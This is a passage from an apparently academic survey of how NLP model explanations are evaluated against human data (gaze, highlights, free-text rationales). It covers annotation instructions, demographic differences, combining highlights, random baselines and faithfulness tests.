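Such a correlation will appear if better models tend to give explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, even if training any one of them for plausibility alone would make its explanations less faithful. The measure also doesn't check what the explanation says. For example, the classifier that relies on the director's name could be part of a system whose explanations also depend on the name but cite the word "superb" as the reason for the answer. The explanation would be false even though it and the answer depend on the same part of the input.

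Researchers can test the content of an explanation by checking whether it helps a reader predict the model's output on new inputs. A reader who is told that the classifier relies on the name will correctly expect it to label "Keller's new film is dreadful" positive, while a reader who is told that it relied on "superb" will wrongly expect a negative label. This test requires no human highlights or masked text, and an explanation that the reader can't understand fails it.

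*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind and found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour on related questions. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with the words a person highlighted, because a convincing but false explanation of the model tends to produce wrong predictions. But an average gain can hide cases where an explanation misleads the reader. If a reader's predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the explanations might have corrected 9 predictions in 100 and made none worse, or corrected 15 and turned 6 right predictions into wrong ones.

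## Which human data to use as a target

Most of the studies described so far compare explanations with some kind of human data, although a test of whether readers can predict a model's next output needs no human highlights. Gaze, highlights and written explanations record different things. Even with one kind of data, the result depends on the instructions people received, who they were and how the researchers combined their answers.

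### What each kind of data records

Gaze data measure reading effort. Readers spend more time on long and rare words regardless of the task, and they do most of their looking before they have decided on a label.

Highlights record the words a person chose afterwards to justify a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that some annotators had to mark words that "support" or "determine" the label, while others had to mark words that are "essential" or merely "relevant". Some of the data were collected for another purpose. In MultiRC, people marked sentences so that the dataset's creators could check that each question required several of them. Annotators may also be limited in what they can mark. In e-SNLI, as DeYoung and colleagues describe, annotators who explained a "neutral" label could mark words only in the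 second sentence. A model that compares the two sentences will therefore lose points for a faithful highlight that includes words from the first.

A highlight doesn't show how a person combined the marked words. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives an example in which one sentence mentions a manipulator's metaphor and the other says that he created a simile. Annotators marked largely the same words but split almost evenly over the label. One argued that every metaphor is a simile, another that he could have created a simile as well, and a third that the two are different figures of speech. Across the dataset, agreement on highlights did not correlate with agreement on labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found something similar among HateXplain posts that annotators disagreed about calling hateful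 or offensive. The average overlap (IOU) between two annotators' highlights was 0.59 when they chose different labels and 0.57 when they chose the same one.

Free-text explanations record the annotator's argument, which may depend on a fact that isn't in the input. In an e-SNLI example, a race dog runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in the other. The written explanation of the contradiction is that people don't usually have a race track in their yard. A free-text explanation that quotes nothing from the input can't be compared with a model highlight.

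People can turn free-text explanations into highlights, but the results differ from the original annotators' highlights. For *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators read 201 e-SNLI explanations and marked the words that supported each one. Their highlights had an intersection over union (IOU) of 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original highlights, even though the original annotators had written their explanations around the words they marked.

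### How instructions change highlights

Annotators mark much more text when they must find all the relevant words rather than just enough of them. In DeYoung and colleagues' validation data, ordinary highlights cover 7% of a film review and exhaustive ones 19%. For reports of medical trials, the shares are 1.4% and 4.5%. These comparisons are approximate because only some of the texts have exhaustive highlights. Suppose a model highlights exactly the 19% that an exhaustive annotator would mark, and the ordinary highlight lies inside it. Scored against the ordinary highlight, the model's highlight has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.39 and a token F1 of 0.56.

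According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, typical instructions encourage annotators to highlight just enough text to support the label. In one example, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it. The quoted phrase is enough to justify a negative label, but the refusal is also evidence. A model trained to match the short highlight learns to omit the refusal from its explanation, which lowers its comprehensiveness score if it used the refusal to make its prediction. Exhaustive highlights avoid this problem but take time. Annotators needed about five minutes for a film review, and medical professionals needed 31 minutes for a trial report.

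Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested different wordings of the instructions given to annotators. They gave workers 100 film-review sentences along with the correct sentiment of each, and three people marked each sentence under each version of the instructions. The last two columns of the table give the agreement (kappa) between the workers' highlights and two explanation methods for BERT.

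| Instruction | Words marked | Share that are stop words | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, with short examples | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Supporting parts, with long examples | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

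Integrated Gradients beats the plain gradient under the removal instruction and loses to it under the other four. A paper could therefore report either method as more plausible, depending on the instruction, even with the same model and sentences. The kappas somewhat overstate agreement because Chiang and Lee used the best match among the three annotators for each sentence.

The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between annotators on these sentences, while worked examples did not improve agreement. Most of these patterns did not hold on CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, so the removal instruction isn't always better. The instruction also has the same weakness as removing one word at a time. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", deleting only "great" or only "liked" would hardly lower a reader's confidence, so an annotator who followed the instruction exactly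 might mark neither.

Careless workers also add variation. On the common-sense questions, about 17% of the answers from the least selectively recruited group of workers had no marked words, although the instructions said such answers would be rejected. Chiang and Lee picked their workers by hand for the comparison of instructions.

In some of the datasets described earlier, annotators were given the label and had to justify it even if they would have chosen another. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose a label before explaining it, because explaining other people's choices is error-prone and a fixed label may suit some groups better than others. Brandl and Eberle had annotators of climate claims mark the evidence before choosing a label, which may make annotators less likely to look only for words that support a decision they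 have already made.

None of these studies tests the effect of the order of the steps. It may matter, because Jakobsen and colleagues also used the removal instruction on CoS-E questions, and their annotators marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. But the questions and workers also differed, so the order may not explain the difference.

### Webcam gaze as a substitute for highlights

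A practical advantage of gaze is that people can do the task while a camera records them. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, investigated whether recordings from ordinary webcams could replace highlights. They used WebQAmGaze, a dataset in which people read short passages to answer a question they had already seen. It had 126 participants for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German. The highlights were the correct answers, which averaged two or three words in passages of 80 to 97 words.

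To measure how well gaze recovers the highlighted words, the researchers computed the probability that a random answer word got a longer look than a random other word from the same passage (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance). Gaze averaged about 0.6 for English and Spanish and about 0.7 for German, so it gives some information about where the answer is but would be a poor substitute for any single highlight. Relevance propagation did better, with averages from 0.67 to 0.96, but these scores are less impressive than they sound because the models were trained to output the answer and the researchers dropped the passages on which the models did badly.

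Recovery was worse for longer answers and for answers near the end of a passage, perhaps because readers had already looked at many other words by then. The tracker was also less accurate for people who wore glasses. In a check with ten people, using one laptop and constant lighting, its calibration accuracy averaged 20% for the four who wore glasses and 54% for the other six.

A noisy target might still be good enough to compare explanation methods, because errors partly average out over many texts. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by their agreement with highlights and again by their agreement with gaze, for four models (mBERT, a smaller version of it, and two sizes of XLM-R) in each of the three languages. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 cases, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.97.

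The significance is probably overstated. With five methods and no ties, a Spearman correlation can change only in steps of 0.1, and only a perfect one would be significant at the 5% level. The reported significance presumably comes from pooling the three training runs of each model, which are not independent. The disagreements also follow a pattern, in that first-layer attention tends to rank higher against gaze than against highlights. It also agreed well with ordinary reading in the earlier comparisons, so a researcher who chooses a method by gaze may end up with one that resembles reading.

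Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam data can't yet fully replace good highlights but are useful when nobody can collect them. This seems right for questions whose answer is a phrase in the text, because people have to look at that phrase. It may not hold for sentiment, where readers can recognise a word such as "superb" at a glance. The answer itself is also not quite a reason for choosing it, since the surrounding words may be what identifies it as the answer. The study doesn't test faithfulness, so even a perfect match between the rankings would not show which method describes the models best.

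### How much people differ

Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights from 744 Black, Latino and white annotators, with each group split into people under 36 and people over 37. The annotators marked reviews of products and services, common-sense questions, and 263 of the film-review sentences for which ZuCo has gaze data. One person from each of the six resulting groups marked each text.

The comparison covers only texts that all six people labelled the same way: 209 of 480 product reviews, 152 of 263 film sentences and 161 of 500 questions. These are probably the clearer texts, so people may disagree more over a typical text. On the two sentiment datasets, the highlights of young Black annotators agreed least with those of the other groups.

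Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups' highlights with those of 16 transformers. On sentiment, the models agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones in every ethnic group, except among white annotators of film sentences. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the language of the training data may favour some age groups. The percentage of words that each group marked, shown in the table, may be a simpler explanation.

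| Annotators | Product reviews, older | Product reviews, younger | Film sentences, older | Film sentences, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 25.1 |
| Latino | 31.5 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 27.8 |
| White | 34.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 32.7 |

Older annotators marked more words in every case but one, which was also the only case where the models agreed better with younger annotators. The researchers matched the length of the model highlights to each group's average. Two random highlights of equal length have a token F1 of about the share of words marked, so for film sentences, chance alone would give an F1 of about 0.33 with young white annotators and 0.25 with young Black annotators. That difference of 0.08 is larger than the average gap of 0.054 between the best and worst groups. The models' average F1 was 0.29, roughly what random words would score.

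This doesn't show that the models treat the groups alike. Length also can't explain why young Black annotators agreed least with other people on product reviews, because three other groups marked less on those reviews. But without a correction for length, the comparison with models is weak evidence that the models reason more like older people.

Readers also differ. Brandl and Hollenstein (2022), in *Every word counts*, correlated first-layer attention with the gaze of individual readers instead of an average reader. The readers were native speakers of 13 languages, and most also read in English. For mBERT, the average correlation for people reading their native language ranged from 0.27 for English to 0.57 for Greek.

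People who skipped more words agreed less with mBERT, with a correlation of −0.41 when they read in their own language and −0.34 when they read in English as a second language. Among second-language readers, a larger English vocabulary was also correlated with lower agreement (−0.42). On the same kind of English text, agreement averaged 0.26 for native speakers and 0.30 to 0.34 for the other groups. Skilled readers skip words they can guess, while BERT's first layer spreads its attention widely. Recruiting slower readers could therefore raise a plausibility score without improving the explanation. Nearly all the participants were students, and most were under 30, so the range among readers in general is presumably wider.

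### Combining several people's highlights

Researchers who collect several highlights per text usually merge them into one. The union keeps every word that anyone marked, the intersection keeps the words that everyone marked, and the majority keeps those that more than half marked. Suppose three people explain the positive label of "The plot is thin but the acting is superb":

- Ana marks "acting" and "superb".
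- Ben marks "the acting is superb".
- Cara marks "but" and "superb".

The classifier's own highlight is still {but, superb}.

| Target | Words | Share of sentence | Token F1 of {but, superb} | Expected F1 of two random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | but, the, acting, is, superb | 56% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Majority | acting, superb | 22% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Intersection | superb | 11% | 0.67 | 0.15 |

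The union is five times as long as the intersection, and no annotator marked every word in the union. The model's highlight scores best against the intersection, the shortest target here, but a longer highlight would do better against the union.

The choice of target can also change the model's highlight, because researchers often keep as many of the model's top words as the target contains. With the intersection as the target, the classifier's highlight shrinks to "superb" and its F1 is 1. With the union, the highlight grows to five words. The fifth is chosen from words tied at an importance score of zero, and the F1 is 0.6 or 0.8 depending on which one is chosen.

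The best rule for combining annotations depends on what the annotators had to do. If each marked only enough evidence to support the label, different people may have picked different parts of it, and the union comes closer to a full list of the evidence. If each marked everything relevant, keeping what the majority marked is a reasonable way to remove careless marks. The intersection can easily be empty, for example when one person marks "great" and another marks "liked".

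Scoring the model against each person separately avoids having to choose a single target. The classifier's highlight has an F1 of 0.50 against Ana's, 0.33 against Ben's and 1 against Cara's, for an average of 0.61. Reporting only the best match would give a score of 1.

### What to report with an overlap score

An overlap score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a random highlight of the same length. Long highlights overlap by chance, as the comparison between age groups shows. On CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues found that random scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.594 against human highlights, higher than gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544). Without the random baseline, a reader might think that gradients and LIME had found most of what people marked.

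Agreement between people shows how high a score is reasonable to expect. It should be measured in the same way as the model's agreement with people. In the example, the average F1 is 0.50 between two annotators but 0.72 between an annotator and the majority, because each annotator helps to determine the majority. Some of the agreement figures in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark also compare annotators with the majority. The classifier's 0.61 is higher than the agreement between two people (0.50) and much higher than the 0.25 that two random words would average.

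These comparisons do not test whether the output depended on "but" and "superb". The report therefore also needs a faithfulness test, such as the comprehensiveness of 0.55 calculated earlier, reported alongside the result for random words. Otherwise, an explanation that falsely highlights "superb" for the classifier that uses only the director's name would look like a success.

The suitable data also depend on the purpose of the comparison. To find shortcuts, a developer should look for words that the explanation marks but no person did. Exhaustive highlights are worth the extra effort here, because short ones would produce many false alarms. Explanations for users need judgements from people like those users, and GPT-4's rankings can replace these only after being checked against such judgements. For improving a classifier, highlights should be weighed against spending the same effort on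 labelling more texts, which helped more in the study of cancer reports. Gaze is the obvious choice for modelling human reading, preferably with each reader's data kept separate.

| Purpose | Suitable human data | Measure to report with it | What agreement would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts | Exhaustive highlights, combined by union | Change in output when the unmarked words that the explanation ranks highly are removed or replaced | That the model has no shortcuts, since the explanation may have missed them |
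| Informing users | Ratings, free text or short highlights from people like the users | How well users predict the model's output on new inputs, including cases where it is wrong | That the explanation is true of the model |
| Improving a classifier | Highlights with documented instructions | Performance on familiar and unfamiliar texts, compared with training on more labels; effect of deleting the marked words | That the model relies more on the marked words |
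| Modelling human reading | Gaze from individual readers | Correlation after accounting for word length and frequency; correlation between readers | That the words people looked at were reasons for a label, or that the model's output depended on them |
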